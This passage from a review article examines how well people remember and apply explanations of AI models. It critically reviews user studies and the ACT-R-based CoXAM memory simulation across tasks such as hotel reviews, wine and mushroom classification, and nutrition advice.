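An explanation can also go out of date. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues (2025), in *Loss in Value*, had 69 people predict an AI player's next move in an enlarged version of noughts and crosses. About half saw explanations that included the five moves the AI had rated highest on its previous turn. Many people liked this list, and the next move was often on it as long as the game continued in the same direction. When the latest move changed the course of the game, people who had seen the list still chose from it more often than those who hadn't, and made worse predictions. Both groups saw explanations of some kind, so the experiment doesn't show how either would compare with people who saw none.

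Hamid and colleagues also found that scoring answers as right or wrong hid most of the differences between the groups. They measured how much lower the AI rated the predicted move than the move it made. For example, if the AI rates its own move at 60, a prediction rated 55 has an error of 5 and one rated 10 has an error of 50. The groups differed visibly on six of the 17 predictions with this measure, but on only one when answers were scored as right or wrong. The list tended to help people on three of the six and mislead them on the other three, so an overall average could easily hide its effects. Many of the earlier experiments may have missed such effects because they scored answers only as right or wrong.

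### Formats that did help

A global explanation worked best in the hotel-review study. Arora and colleagues fitted a linear surrogate to BERT's outputs for about 13,700 additional reviews, and it agreed with BERT on 88 per cent of them. They took from it the 20 words that counted most towards "genuine" and the 20 that counted most towards "fake". One group saw this list throughout training, along with highlights based on the surrogate's weights. Other groups saw the highlights without the list, or local explanations from LIME or integrated gradients.

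Participants had to predict each output and edit the review to make the model less confident in its label, without changing what the review said about the stay. The table shows the results for BERT. The editing columns come from the test phase, when participants no longer saw the explanations.

| Explanation in training | Correct predictions | Confidence lost through edits | Labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
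| None | 57.1% | 9.2 points | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 points | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 points | 13.6% |
| Surrogate's weights | 60.5% | 14.9 points | 21.3% |
| Surrogate's weights and word list | 55.7% | 23.6 points | 31.6% |

Only the group with the word list differed significantly (p < .05) from the group without explanations on either measure of editing. It reversed more than twice as many labels as the group without explanations but was no better at predicting the labels.

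Arora and colleagues had expected that people might learn a few associations without understanding how they combine. Predicting a label requires weighing all the words in a review against each other, while editing the review to shift the model's prediction requires knowing only the direction in which a few words push it. This resembles the distinction between gist and exact numbers in fuzzy-trace theory. A person who remembers that certain words make the model more likely to label a review fake has retained something useful from the explanation, but a prediction test may not detect it.

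The edits also provide some direct evidence of memory. During the test, 18.2 per cent of insertions contained a word from the list, about the same as the 17.1 per cent in training, when people could see the list. People must have remembered some of the words, or at least chosen similar ones. It is unclear how many of these words they would have inserted anyway, because the paper gives no figure for people who never saw the list. The list also reappeared after every test review, so nobody had to remember it for long.

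How people receive an explanation may also matter. In the main study by Mindlin and colleagues, one group read a report with all the explanations for each case, while the other chose questions from a panel and got the answers in a chat window. Before and after this phase, both groups predicted the incomes of the same ten people without help. The two groups started out equal, but the one that chose its questions did better on the final test (p = .004). Again, the study had no comparison group without explanations.

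The analysis also excluded 93 of the 200 people recruited. One reason for exclusion was using an attribute called "Work Life Balance" to justify an answer in the final test. Its values were random, and the explanations always presented it as the least important. Mindlin and colleagues meant this as an attention check, but people who had paid attention and then forgotten would also have failed it. The remaining 107 people probably remembered the explanations better than an average user would.

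Among participants who chose their own questions, those who asked more about individual attributes scored higher on the final test (a correlation of 0.51). The best performers made particular use of a question about what would happen if one attribute changed and the rest stayed the same. That question may teach people more, or it may just appeal to people who were trying harder. Participants rated its answers the least useful. Hase and Bansal likewise found no evidence that the explanations people rated highly were the ones that helped them predict.

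### Predicting well and naming the right attributes

A few experiments also asked people which attributes the model used. In *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022), people played a game in which they fed a pack of imaginary creatures. In each of 12 rounds, a player chose zero to six leaves from each of five plants, and a hidden model determined how much the pack grew or shrank. After every second round, players saw their last two choices and the results. Half the players also saw counterfactual explanations, which showed a choice that would have worked better. The players chose inputs for the model instead of predicting its outputs, but they too made each choice without seeing the explanation.

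In the first experiment, more leaves of plant 2 made the pack grow, up to a limit of five, but only if the player also chose one or two leaves of plant 4 and at least four of plant 5. A random choice had about a 12 per cent chance (2/7 × 3/7) of meeting both conditions. Players without explanations therefore rarely saw anything work, and after 12 rounds all 19 of them still had the smallest possible pack. The group with explanations made steady progress. The second experiment dropped the condition on plant 5, which raised the chance of success to 29 per cent. Some players without explanations then made progress, but those with explanations still did much better.

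These players may have done better in the game without understanding the model. Each explanation included five numbers that would have produced a better result, and a player could remember them for a few seconds and enter them in the next round without knowing which plants matter. Kuhl and colleagues contrast their result with a 2009 experiment by Lim, Dey and Avrahami, in which people saw explained examples of an abstract system and then took a separate test. People who got what-if explanations there did no better than a control group. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that their own players learned more because they were actively involved. The results may also differ because a separate test gives people no chance to copy the last suggestion.

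A companion study, *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022), gave all players counterfactual explanations. One group saw the smallest change that would have improved the result, and the other saw only changes that led to a combination in the model's training data. After each experiment, players marked which plants had been relevant. The table shows how many of the five plants they classified correctly on average. Random guessing would average 2.5.

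| Experiment | Larger packs | Plants classified correctly | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three plants matter | with explanations | 3.0 with, 1.9 without | yes |
| Two plants matter | with explanations | 3.2 with, 3.0 without | no |
| Two kinds of explanation | smallest change | 2.9 smallest change, 3.2 training data | no |

In the last two experiments, the players with the larger packs were not significantly better at naming the relevant plants, and in the companion study they did no better than chance. People can therefore get better results from a model without knowing more about what it depends on.

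The score is a crude measure of knowledge, however. In the first experiment, a player who marked no plant as relevant would get two points, for the two irrelevant plants. In the second, the same answer would get three. The groups without explanations averaged almost exactly these scores, so their apparent improvement from 1.9 to 3.0 may come partly from the scoring. In the second experiment, all the players with explanations recognised that plant 2 mattered, compared with 57 per cent of the others, a clear difference that the total score doesn't show.

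The opposite pattern also occurs. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by van der Waa and colleagues in which a simulated app advised people with diabetes on insulin doses. Explanations that contrasted two rules helped participants identify the attribute that had decided the advice, but did not help them predict the advice. Predicting an output also requires knowing how much the attribute matters and at what value the output changes.

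### Explanations written by language models

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences. These explanations have no weights to recall, but they can imply how the model will answer other questions. In 2023, Chen and colleagues proposed testing this with a measure called counterfactual simulatability. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) illustrates it with a model that answers "yes" when asked whether dolphins swim and explains that "all aquatic animals swim". A reader should infer that the model will also say "yes" about starfish. If the model says "no", its explanation has misled the reader about how it answers, even though its answer about dolphins was correct.

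The score covers only questions to which the explanation implies an answer. A question about whether camels swim wouldn't count, because the explanation is about aquatic animals. If an explanation implies answers to ten other questions and the model gives the implied answer to seven, the explanation scores 70 per cent.

The idea is harder to apply when the model writes longer texts. Suppose its explanation is that a news summary should include the key event. A reader can then infer that its summary of an article about the opening ceremony of the 2024 Olympics will mention the ceremony, but not its exact wording. So the test has to compare the content of the expected and actual summaries.

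A high score alone doesn't show that the explanation helped, because readers might have guessed the new answers anyway. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* handles this with two rounds of predictions. If P stands for whoever makes the prediction, then

first prediction = P(original question, original answer, new question)

second prediction = P(original question, original answer, explanation, new question)

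The explanation's effect is the difference in accuracy between the two rounds. The first round serves as the baseline, like the control group in the experiments on text and image classifiers.

In the second round, however, people can still see the explanation, so the test measures whether they can generalise from it, not whether they remember it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses two such rounds, with both human participants and language models as predictors. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) have a language model make the predictions and give it the original question, the answer and the explanation along with the new question. They also instruct it not to assume that the other model will answer correctly. Human participants need the same warning, since otherwise they may give the answer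 they believe to be true.

Experiments in which language models make the predictions test the quality of explanations and can show whether they would be worth remembering, but they don't measure human memory. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined explanations of unusual behaviour and mistakes by two language models, one small and one large. Five other models, ranging from the fairly weak Gemma-3-12B to the much stronger Opus 4.8, predicted how the behaviour would change if the input changed. The original explanations gave them no advantage over reading the conversation alone.

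After the two models were trained to explain themselves, their explanations helped the weak predictors but made the strong ones less accurate. The trained models tended to confidently name specific changes that would alter their behaviour, but they were often wrong. If people respond like the strong predictors, those who remember such an explanation would predict less accurately than those who forget it. This is a guess, because the experiment had no human participants.

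None of these studies tests what people retain from a language model's explanation once it is gone. Hase and Bansal's results for an older kind of explanation suggest that removing it could make a large difference. Their prototype explanations pointed to a similar case that the model had learned from. When people could see one while predicting an altered version of the explained case, their accuracy rose by 9.5 points (p = .03). When they studied the explanations beforehand and then predicted new cases without them, their accuracy fell by 2.6 points, which was not significant. The two tests also used different kinds of cases, so removing the explanation may not account for the whole difference. In the dolphin example, the inference about starfish is easy while the sentence about aquatic animals is on the screen. A week later, the reader would have to remember both the sentence and that it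 described the model's reasoning, not a fact about animals.

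## Models of the user's memory: counting what must be held in mind and simulating recall

Testing every new explanation on hundreds of people is slow and expensive. Some researchers have therefore tried to predict how hard an explanation will be to remember, either by counting its parts or by simulating a person who learns and forgets them.

### Counting the parts of a chart

In 2020, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, in *COGAM*, counted the parts of explanations drawn as charts. An attribute with a single weight appears as one bar. An attribute with a curved effect gets its own line graph, which they divided into "visual chunks" wherever the line turns from rising to falling or back. A curve that rises, falls and rises again has three chunks. They estimated the mental load of a whole explanation as

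load = curve chunks + α × straight-line graphs + β × bars

They timed 305 people studying charts they knew they would have to remember, to find α and β. In the regression, each extra bar lengthened the reading time by about 5 per cent, each extra straight-line graph by 7, and each extra chunk of a curve by 4. A bar therefore adds about 1.2 times as much reading time as a chunk. The paper gives β as 0.686, but that is the time a bar adds relative to a straight-line graph. The evidence that chunks matter at all is weak, because explanations with more line graphs nearly always had more chunks too. With the number of graphs held constant, extra chunks went with shorter reading times.

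In the main study, 398 people each studied one of three explanations of Boston house prices, using bars, line graphs or a mixture. Abdul and colleagues then took the explanation away and asked people to draw the curves and set the weights for four attributes from memory. The house-price study by Bo and colleagues came four years later, so it was not the first to test factor recall, though it may have been the first to test it separately for typical and atypical cases.

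Abdul and colleagues scored the answers by turning each person's drawings and weights back into a formula and measuring how closely its predictions matched the explanation's. People who had seen bars or the mixture did better than those who had seen only line graphs (p < .0001). This result doesn't show how well anyone knew the weights, because the score combines weights and curves, and a straight line is easier to reproduce than a wiggly one.

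Once people could see the explanation again, they had to work out how much the price would change if one attribute changed. This time they did best with the line graphs and worst with the bars. One participant complained that the multipliers "relied on me doing a large portion of the math".

### A memory that fades

A count of chunks does not predict which number a person will forget, or when. CoXAM, which Bin Rawshan and colleagues present in *Rules or Weights?*, simulates a person who learns an explanation and then tries to recall it. It covers two kinds of global explanation. The first is the list of weights, where a positive total means Type 2 and a negative one means Type 1. The second, which they call rules, is a decision tree, a flowchart that compares one attribute at a time with a threshold. One path classifies a wine as Type 2 if it has more than 11 per cent alcohol, a vinegar taint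 below 0.56 and sulphates above 0.5.

CoXAM takes its model of memory from ACT-R, a long-established theory of the mind that can run as a computer program. (*COGENT* (Chi, Davies and colleagues, 2026) also draws partly on ACT-R, using language models to simulate users of desktop software.) In ACT-R, a chunk is a small record in memory, not a visual chunk. Each weight is one chunk containing an attribute's name and a number, and the name is the cue for retrieving it. A tree needs four kinds of chunk: the attribute that a node tests, the threshold at that node, the node that each branch leads to, and the label at the end of a path.

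How easily a chunk comes to mind depends on its activation:

activation = ln(1/√t₁ + 1/√t₂ + … + 1/√tₙ) − mismatches + noise

Here t₁ to tₙ are the times since each past use of the chunk, and both reading and recalling it count as uses. The person retrieves the chunk with the highest activation if it is above a retrieval threshold, and otherwise retrieves nothing. Because of the noise, a chunk exactly at the threshold has a 50 per cent chance of retrieval.

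As an illustration, suppose somebody uses a weight ten times at one-minute intervals. Leaving out noise and mismatches, and measuring time in seconds, the activation is

one minute after the last use: ln(1/√60 + 1/√120 + … + 1/√600) ≈ −0.43

one week after the last use: ln(10/√604,800) ≈ −4.35

The paper doesn't state the unit of time. If the unit were minutes, both numbers would be about 2 higher, but the drop between them would be the same. Whether the person still remembers the weight after a week depends on the retrieval threshold, which Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted to each participant but did not publish. In *CoAX*, whose simulation stores whole cases instead of factors, they considered thresholds between −2.8 and −1.5. If those thresholds and a unit of one second applied here, the weight would be easy to recall after a minute but forgotten after a week. A case seen only once would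 be forgotten after between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes, depending on the threshold.

The equation also has a consequence for typical and atypical cases. When the delay is much longer than the practice session, all the uses are about equally old, so

activation ≈ ln(number of uses) − ½ ln(delay)

A chunk therefore stays above the threshold for a time proportional to the square of the number of uses, so doubling the practice makes it last four times as long. Someone who sees three small houses for every large one would remember the factors for small houses nine times as long as those for large ones. Nobody has tested this prediction.

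The simulated person can recall the wrong number when a cue partly matches another memory. If two nodes of a tree both test vinegar taint, the cue for one threshold nearly matches the other threshold too, and the mismatch lowers that threshold's activation by only 1. One student in the interviews made this kind of error, comparing a wine with a threshold of 0.56 instead of 0.72.

The same thing could happen with separate factors for small and large houses, although Bin Rawshan and colleagues did not apply CoXAM to such explanations. Suppose a person tries to recall what a bathroom adds to a large house ($57,000) but has used the figure for small houses ($16,000) three times as often. After a long delay, the extra practice raises the activation of the wrong figure by ln 3 ≈ 1.1, slightly more than the 1 it loses for the mismatch, so the person is more likely to answer $16,000. Practice and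 interference together produce this error, although they looked like rival explanations of errors on atypical cases. The error is recognisable because the person answers with the small-house figure itself, not something in between.

### Three ways to predict an output

Bin Rawshan and colleagues used the interviews with 24 students mentioned earlier to identify three strategies for predicting a label, and CoXAM includes a version of each.

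The first is approximate calculation. The simulated person picks some of the attributes, reads or recalls their weights, multiplies each weight by its attribute's value, and adds up these contributions. The strength of the evidence is the absolute value of the total divided by the sum of the contributions' absolute values. Contributions of +6 and −4 give 2/10 = 0.2, while +6 and +4 give 10/10 = 1.

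The second strategy, called feature attribution, replaces the exact weights with rough ones. Each rough weight starts at +1 or −1, depending only on the sign of the weight on the screen, and then changes with feedback. Suppose that a rough weight is +1 with a variance of 1, the attribute's value is 1, and the simulated person thinks both labels equally likely. If the AI's answer is Type 2, the weight rises to 1.4 and the variance shrinks to 0.8. The explanation is used only to set the starting signs, so the rough weights are close to a gist memory of direction, refined by experience with the AI's outputs.

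The third strategy is to follow the tree from the top. The evidence is the sum of the distances between the case's values and the thresholds along the path. Summing is an odd choice, because a case that barely passes one threshold should be doubtful even if it clearly passes the others.

CoXAM then converts evidence into a probability of choosing the label it favours and a time to decide:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−2 × effort × evidence / noise²))

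time = (effort / evidence) × tanh(effort × evidence / noise²)

The decision noise is separate from the noise in memory. When the decision noise is 1 and the evidence is 0.2, an effort of 1 gives a 60 per cent chance of choosing the favoured label. Tripling the effort raises the chance to 77 per cent, but the decision takes about eight times as long. Reading an item adds one second and each mental calculation adds two. In 5 per cent of cases, the simulated person guesses.

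To choose a strategy and an amount of effort, CoXAM weighs accuracy against time:

value = probability of being right − γ × expected time

The number γ represents how much a person minds spending a second, and it differs between people. A small neural network is trained beforehand on other data sets to learn which choices tend to have the highest value. The table shows the percentage of the time each strategy was right in the simulations.

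| Strategy | Mushrooms, explanation in view | Mushrooms, hidden | Wine, explanation in view | Wine, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate calculation | 64.6 | 60.9 | 48.6 | 49.1 |
| Feature attribution | 49.4 | 56.1 | 75.5 | 73.5 |
| Following the tree | 74.6 | 63.2 | 72.1 | 65.5 |

Simulated participants rarely used calculation on wine or feature attribution on mushrooms, so the figures for those combinations are uncertain by five or six points.

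On the wine task, with the explanation in view, using feature attribution was 3.4 points more accurate than following the tree but took 2.5 seconds longer. The tree is therefore the better choice for anyone willing to give up more than about 1.4 points of accuracy for each second saved. Simulated participants who had both kinds of explanation mostly used the tree.

### Why a tree is easier to lose than a list of weights

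In the study's larger trees, a path from top to bottom passes through three nodes. A person working from memory has to retrieve the attribute, the threshold and the next node at each one, and then the label at the end, which makes ten retrievals. If, for example, each retrieval succeeds 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the person recalls the whole path 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60 per cent of the time.

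With six weights and the same chance of recalling each, the person recalls all six 74 per cent of the time and at least five 97 per cent of the time. Forgetting one often doesn't change the predicted label. Suppose the six contributions are +5, −3, +2, −1, +1 and −0.5, which total +3.5 and give the label Type 2. The total stays positive if the person forgets any one of them except the +5.

A person who forgets the path through the tree can still guess and be right half the time. If people remembered 60 per cent of paths, their answers would match the tree's in about 80 per cent of cases. People should therefore predict well above chance even if their memory of the tree is fragile.

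### What people did with rules and with weights

Bin Rawshan and colleagues recruited 340 people through Prolific, not counting another 300 who failed a comprehension test. Each person predicted the output of an AI model of wine quality or mushroom edibility for 40 cases. One group was given explanations as weights, one as a tree, and a hybrid group as one or the other at random. Participants could see the explanation for some cases but not others, and they saw the AI's answer after every prediction. The explanations agreed with the AI on 90 per cent of the cases, so anyone who followed them perfectly would have scored 90 per cent.

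People with a tree did clearly worse when they couldn't see it. Their accuracy fell from 78.7 to 63.9 per cent on mushrooms and from 74.8 to 63.9 per cent on wine. Guessing would score 50 per cent, so they kept about half of their advantage over guessing. If everyone who lost the path guessed, this would correspond to each of ten retrievals having a 93 or 94 per cent chance of succeeding.

Accuracy did not fall significantly on either task for people given weights, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues concluded that people can internalise weights more easily than rules. The mushroom results are poor evidence for this. People who could see the weights were right only 65.6 per cent of the time, compared with 78.7 per cent for people who could see the tree, so their accuracy had little room to fall towards guessing. If they had lost half of their advantage over guessing, as people with trees did,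 they would have scored about 58 per cent. By a rough calculation, the study could have detected a fall of that size, but not a fall of four points, which would be a quarter of the advantage.

On wine, people who had seen weights were right 72.3 per cent of the time once the weights were hidden, significantly more often than people who had seen a tree, who were right 63.9 per cent of the time once it was hidden. Both groups had the same kind of feedback, so feedback alone can't explain the difference. Seeing the weights must have helped, or seeing the tree must have got in the way.

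However, a tip in the tutorial, rather than memory for the weights, may have helped the people shown weights. Their tutorial screen offered a "possible shortcut", with the example that a high vinegar taint usually makes a wine Type 1 unless its alcohol or sulphates are also high. This one-sentence rule contains no numbers and can be used to predict wines. The tutorial screen for the tree had no such tip, but included a note that people didn't need to copy the tree down because they would see it again. The two groups may therefore have differed in what the tutorial taught them as much as in how memorable their explanations were.

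The simulations are consistent with this doubt. On the wine task, simulated participants given weights mostly used feature attribution, which means remembering the signs of the weights and learning the rest from feedback. On the mushroom task, they more often used approximate calculation, which requires remembering the numerical values. One student who tried to do the mushroom task from memory said of the weights, "I just remember the first one".

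Any advantage of weights doesn't extend to weights that change from case to case. In *CoAX*, where each case had its own signed bars, hiding them reduced accuracy on wine from 83.8 to 66.7 per cent, and on incomes from 85.8 to 79.7. Accuracy fell most on the forest-cover task described earlier, to little better than guessing. These falls are partly due to how easy the task was with the bars in view, but such explanations also have no fixed set of weights to learn. Bin Rawshan and colleagues estimated that with the bars hidden, people still tried to add up influences in only 32 to 65 per cent of sessions, depending on the task. In the other sessions, the best-fitting strategy was to compare the case with remembered cases on a few attributes.

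The study of rules and weights also varied how much people had to remember. Some had three weights or a tree two levels deep, and others had six weights or three levels, but the difference had no significant effect on accuracy. This is only weak evidence against the idea that fewer numbers are easier to remember, because the expected effect is small. Recalling a two-level path takes seven retrievals instead of ten. If each retrieval has a 95 per cent chance of success, the shorter path raises the chance of recalling it whole from 60 to 70 per cent. For people with trees, that would add only about three points to accuracy, too little to detect reliably in groups of this size.

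### Changing a case to change the output

In a second session, the same people saw another 40 cases and had to change one attribute, by as little as possible, so that the AI would give the opposite label. This time they got no feedback. On wine, people with weights succeeded 43.6 per cent of the time and people with a tree 26.8 per cent. On mushrooms, the type of explanation made no significant difference.

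Accuracy was lower than in the first session. Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of reasoning backwards, but the two scores aren't directly comparable. A person who guesses a label is right half the time, while a random change to one attribute may reverse the label much less often.

A person who can see the weights can calculate the change. One student had a total of 290 and a weight of 90 for a mushroom's height, and worked out that reducing the height by a little over 3 would bring the total to zero. Nobody managed this without the weights, because the calculation requires both the total and the weight. People instead picked an attribute they thought was influential and changed it until the answer felt different. With a tree, they moved a value across a threshold, usually at the top or bottom of the path. With either explanation, some people repeated a change they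 had made before.

CoXAM's results for wine suggest why trees did so badly. The table shows how often a change reversed the explanation's label and the AI's label, with the explanation in view.

| Strategy | Explanation's label reversed | AI's label reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing a threshold in the tree | 61.3% | 33.2% |
| Adjusting by rough weights | 55.8% | 50.3% |
| Repeating an earlier change | 31.4% | 20.9% |

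Crossing a threshold worked well on the tree itself but often failed on the AI. The tree agreed with the AI on 90 per cent of the original cases, but the two are more likely to disagree on new cases just beyond a threshold, so even perfect memory of the tree wouldn't have solved the problem. The real participants with trees also made smaller changes than those with weights, perhaps because they were aiming for exact thresholds. In the simulations, larger changes were more successful.

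Hiding the explanation lowered the success rate of threshold crossing only from 33.2 to 29.3 per cent, and barely lowered that of rough weights. Bin Rawshan and colleagues take this to mean that memory no longer limited people by the second session, because they had already practised on 40 cases. The success rate was also low with the tree in view, so forgetting could not lower it much further.

### How well the simulation fits

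CoXAM closely reproduces the groups' average accuracy. Across 12 combinations of task, explanation and visibility, the correlation between simulated and human accuracy was .91 for predicting labels and .72 for changing them. Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted three numbers to each participant and then simulated the same participants, so these correlations don't measure how well CoXAM predicts new people.

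A more demanding comparison is how well CoXAM accounts for each person's individual answers, with a penalty for its flexibility. The usual measure is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), for which lower is better:

BIC = 2 × misfit + (number of fitted parameters) × ln(number of answers)

The misfit is the negative log-likelihood, which is small when the simulation gives a high probability to the person's answers. For predicting labels, CoXAM had a lower BIC than every simpler alternative, except for people with a tree on the mushroom task. For them, a model that assumes people follow the tree and make occasional random errors had a lower BIC. It fitted slightly worse, with a misfit of 21.7 against CoXAM's 20.7, but it has one fitted parameter where CoXAM has three. With 40 answers per person, its BIC is 2 × 21.7 + ln 40 ≈ 47.1, and CoXAM's is 2 × 20.7 + 3 ln 40 ≈ 52.5. The simpler model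 doesn't include memory or distinguish between cases with the tree in view and cases with it hidden.

Several of the other alternatives were easy to beat. Tossing a coin for 40 answers gives a misfit of 40 × ln 2 ≈ 27.7 and, with no parameters to fit, a BIC of 55.5. On mushrooms, the alternative that assumed people follow the weights had a misfit of 37.0, far worse than a coin toss. CoXAM's BIC for the same people was 54.1, only slightly better than a coin toss. The simulation in *CoAX* did worse than a coin toss, with a BIC between 25.7 and 26.0, compared with 25.0 for tossing a coin for the 18 answers in each session. Where people had trained with signed bars, two standard machine-learning methods did better than both, at 21.3 and 22.3. Eighteen yes-or-no answers are very little evidence for a simulation with several adjustable parts.

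For the task of changing a label, all but one of the published BIC values are exactly twice the misfit, so they appear to include no penalty for fitted parameters. The main alternative to CoXAM has no fitted parameters, since it assumes that people choose each attribute in proportion to its importance to the AI. Adding the penalty for CoXAM's three parameters would put this alternative narrowly ahead of CoXAM in four of the six conditions.

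The fitted numbers also can't safely be treated as facts about a person's memory. In the simulations, accuracy falls when the retrieval threshold rises, when decisions become noisier, or when the simulated person is less willing to spend time. A wrong answer can therefore come from forgetting, confusion or haste, and forty right-or-wrong answers are hardly enough to separate the three. Nobody asked these participants to state a weight or a threshold, which would have shown directly whether they had the chunks in memory that CoXAM assumes.

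### Beyond a single session

The most obvious gap is that CoXAM's equation for forgetting was fitted to people who had little time to forget. They saw the explanation again every few cases, and the whole study took 51 minutes on average. The value of −4.35 for a week-old weight is therefore an extrapolation from a general theory of memory. Studies of AI advice have tested people days after training, and tests like these would be a much better check on that value.

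CoXAM also has not been tried on numerical outputs, such as house prices, for which rough weights are less useful. It has not been tried on explanations with different factors for typical and atypical cases either, although its equation gives unusually definite predictions about them. Both tasks had two labels and six attributes, and every participant was a student or an online worker with no particular knowledge of wine or mushrooms.

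Bin Rawshan and colleagues have used *CoAX* to run experiments on only simulated people. With the explanations hidden, the simulated people's accuracy rose with the number of training cases and then levelled off, and it fell as the number of attributes grew from one to nine. The researchers present these results as hypotheses for studies with real participants. The hypothesis about attributes deserves caution because real people did about equally well with three weights and with six.

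## Learning while being advised, and what later tests find

People often read an explanation because an AI system is advising them on a decision. Experiments on this kind of advised work test what people learn about the task, such as which foods are high in fat, rather than what they learn about the model's factors. These experiments are indirect evidence on whether people remember the factors, because someone could learn a lot about food from such a system without knowing how it works. The experiments do show whether people take in an explanation when the answer is already in front of them, and some related studies tested people again days or weeks later.

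### Nutrition advice with and without a recommendation

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) showed people pairs of meals and asked which had more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. The study covered eight facts, with three questions on each. The first question measured what participants already knew, the second came with some form of help, and the third measured what they had learned. The 24 questions appeared in random order.

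Each participant received every form of help, because the form varied from fact to fact. With correctness feedback, people answered and then found out only whether they were right. With explained feedback, they also read the fact after answering. In the third form, a simulated AI called the Meal Assistant presented the fact as an explanation, with or without a recommended answer. Its advice was always right, although the instructions warned that it might not be.

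The score for learning compares the share of correct answers on the first questions (before) with the share on the third (after):

if the share rose: learning = (after − before) / (1 − before)

if the share fell: learning = (after − before) / before

Someone who goes from one right answer in three to two has made half of the possible gain and scores 0.5. The score is slightly inflated for people who start above half. Someone who starts with two right answers in three scores 1 for getting one more right, but only −0.5 for getting one fewer. A person with a steady 70 per cent chance of being right would therefore average about 0.1 without learning anything. This bias affects all forms of help alike, so it matters little when comparing them.

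The table shows the average learning scores in the three experiments.

| What the Meal Assistant gave | Participants | Meal Assistant | Correctness feedback | Explained feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| The same, after the person's own first answer | 268 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

In every experiment, people answered better while the Meal Assistant was helping them. But when it recommended an answer, they learned no more than they did from correctness feedback. When it gave only the explanation, they learned significantly more than from correctness feedback (p = .0007), and about as much as from explained feedback. A replication with new participants found the same pattern (the paper gives the number of participants as both 270 and 300).

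Gajos and Mamykina suggest that a recommendation lets people skip the thinking. Someone who reads only that avocados are a significant source of fat has to find the avocado and work out which meal to choose, while someone who also sees the recommended meal can just click on it. However, the experiments did not measure thinking directly, and the screens also differed in where green arrows pointed. The arrows pointed to the recommended answer when there was one and to the explanation when there was not, so people who saw no recommendation may simply have noticed the explanation more.

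The comparison is also between separate experiments, since no participant saw explanations both with and without a recommendation. Most participants in the first experiment were unpaid volunteers, while most in the third were paid workers. This probably doesn't explain the difference in results, because the replication of the third experiment used only volunteers.

The second experiment is the most puzzling because people committed to an answer and then read the fact, as with explained feedback, but learned far less. One difference is that explained feedback told them whether they were right, whereas the Meal Assistant offered advice they could ignore. Gajos and Mamykina also suggest that people may take information from an AI less seriously than the same information from human experts.

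Participants in the house-price study also guessed first and then saw the surrogate's total along with the factors. If they treated the total the way people treated the Meal Assistant's recommendation, many could have copied it without studying the weights.

### Explanations aimed at a likely mistake

A recommendation doesn't always prevent learning. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), 628 people chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes indoor group activities. The AI recommended pilates for her.

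An ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of pilates. A contrastive explanation began with the likely mistake, that many people would choose resistance training for Natalie, and then explained that pilates does more for flexibility. It included only the considerations on which the two exercises differed. To predict such mistakes, Buçinca and colleagues fitted one set of weights to an expert's choices and another to laypeople's.

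Participants made five choices without help, 14 with help, and five more without. The table shows the share of the last five choices that were correct, adjusted for the first five. Guessing would give a score of 0.14.

| Help during the 14 choices | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 0.32 |
| Ordinary explanation | 0.39 |
| Contrast with a randomly chosen exercise | 0.41 |
| Contrast with the person's own first answer | 0.43 |
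| Contrast with the predicted mistake | 0.47 |

Contrasting the recommendation with the predicted mistake worked significantly better than an ordinary explanation (p = .02), though the gain was less than half a question out of five. It is less certain that predicting the mistake helped, because the advantage over a contrast with a randomly chosen exercise was only marginally significant (p = .09). Any comparison may get people to think about why one exercise is better than another.

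The comparison with the group without help is less reliable. Buçinca and colleagues excluded participants who scored below 20 per cent or kept choosing the same exercise, but they describe applying this rule only to the groups with AI. Removing weak participants from those groups alone would make the AI seem to teach more than it did. The comparison between ordinary and contrastive explanations doesn't have this problem.

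The AI's advice came from a weighted formula, as the explanations of house prices did, but participants never saw the weights and were never asked for them. A participant could learn that flexibility deserves more attention without knowing its weight.

Other experiments have found no learning from explanations. In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024), people classified images alone, then with an AI assistant, and then alone again. In all six groups, they were about as accurate at the end as at the start. Like the nutrition and exercise experiments, this one tested people within a single session.

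### Tests of explanations after a delay

A brief search of papers from June 2024 onwards found no experiment that asked people to recall a model's factors a day or more after they had seen an explanation. The closest in content, *Influence of prior and task generated emotions on XAI explanation retention and understanding* (Richter, Schütze and colleagues, 2025), tested recall in the same session. A virtual robot added up points for 24 students' answers to questions about themselves to estimate how willing each student was to take risks. It explained whether each answer, such as the student's political orientation, raised or lowered the estimate. The students then named the features they remembered and said whether each had raised or lowered the estimate, which tests memory of the gist rather than the amounts. Putting students in a fearful or happy mood beforehand made no significant difference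 to how many features they named.

The search found only one delayed test of a model explanation, and it concerned robots. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, taught 39 people how two simulated robots choose their routes. Each robot's route depends on the weights it gives to rewards and penalties. For one robot, the penalty for crossing mud is at least twice that for an ordinary step. Participants never saw these weights. They watched the robots' routes, practised predicting new ones with feedback, and took a test straight away. Thirty of them came back 24 to 36 hours later for a second test.

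In the experiment, one group practiced only by predicting routes, another also explained its predictions, and the third explained what was wrong with an incorrect route before correcting it. From the first test to the second, the group that only predicted got slightly worse and the other two got slightly better. These changes did not differ significantly between groups, either in the number of correct routes (p = .59) or in the size of errors (p = .23), but Narayan takes them as a sign that explaining improves retention.

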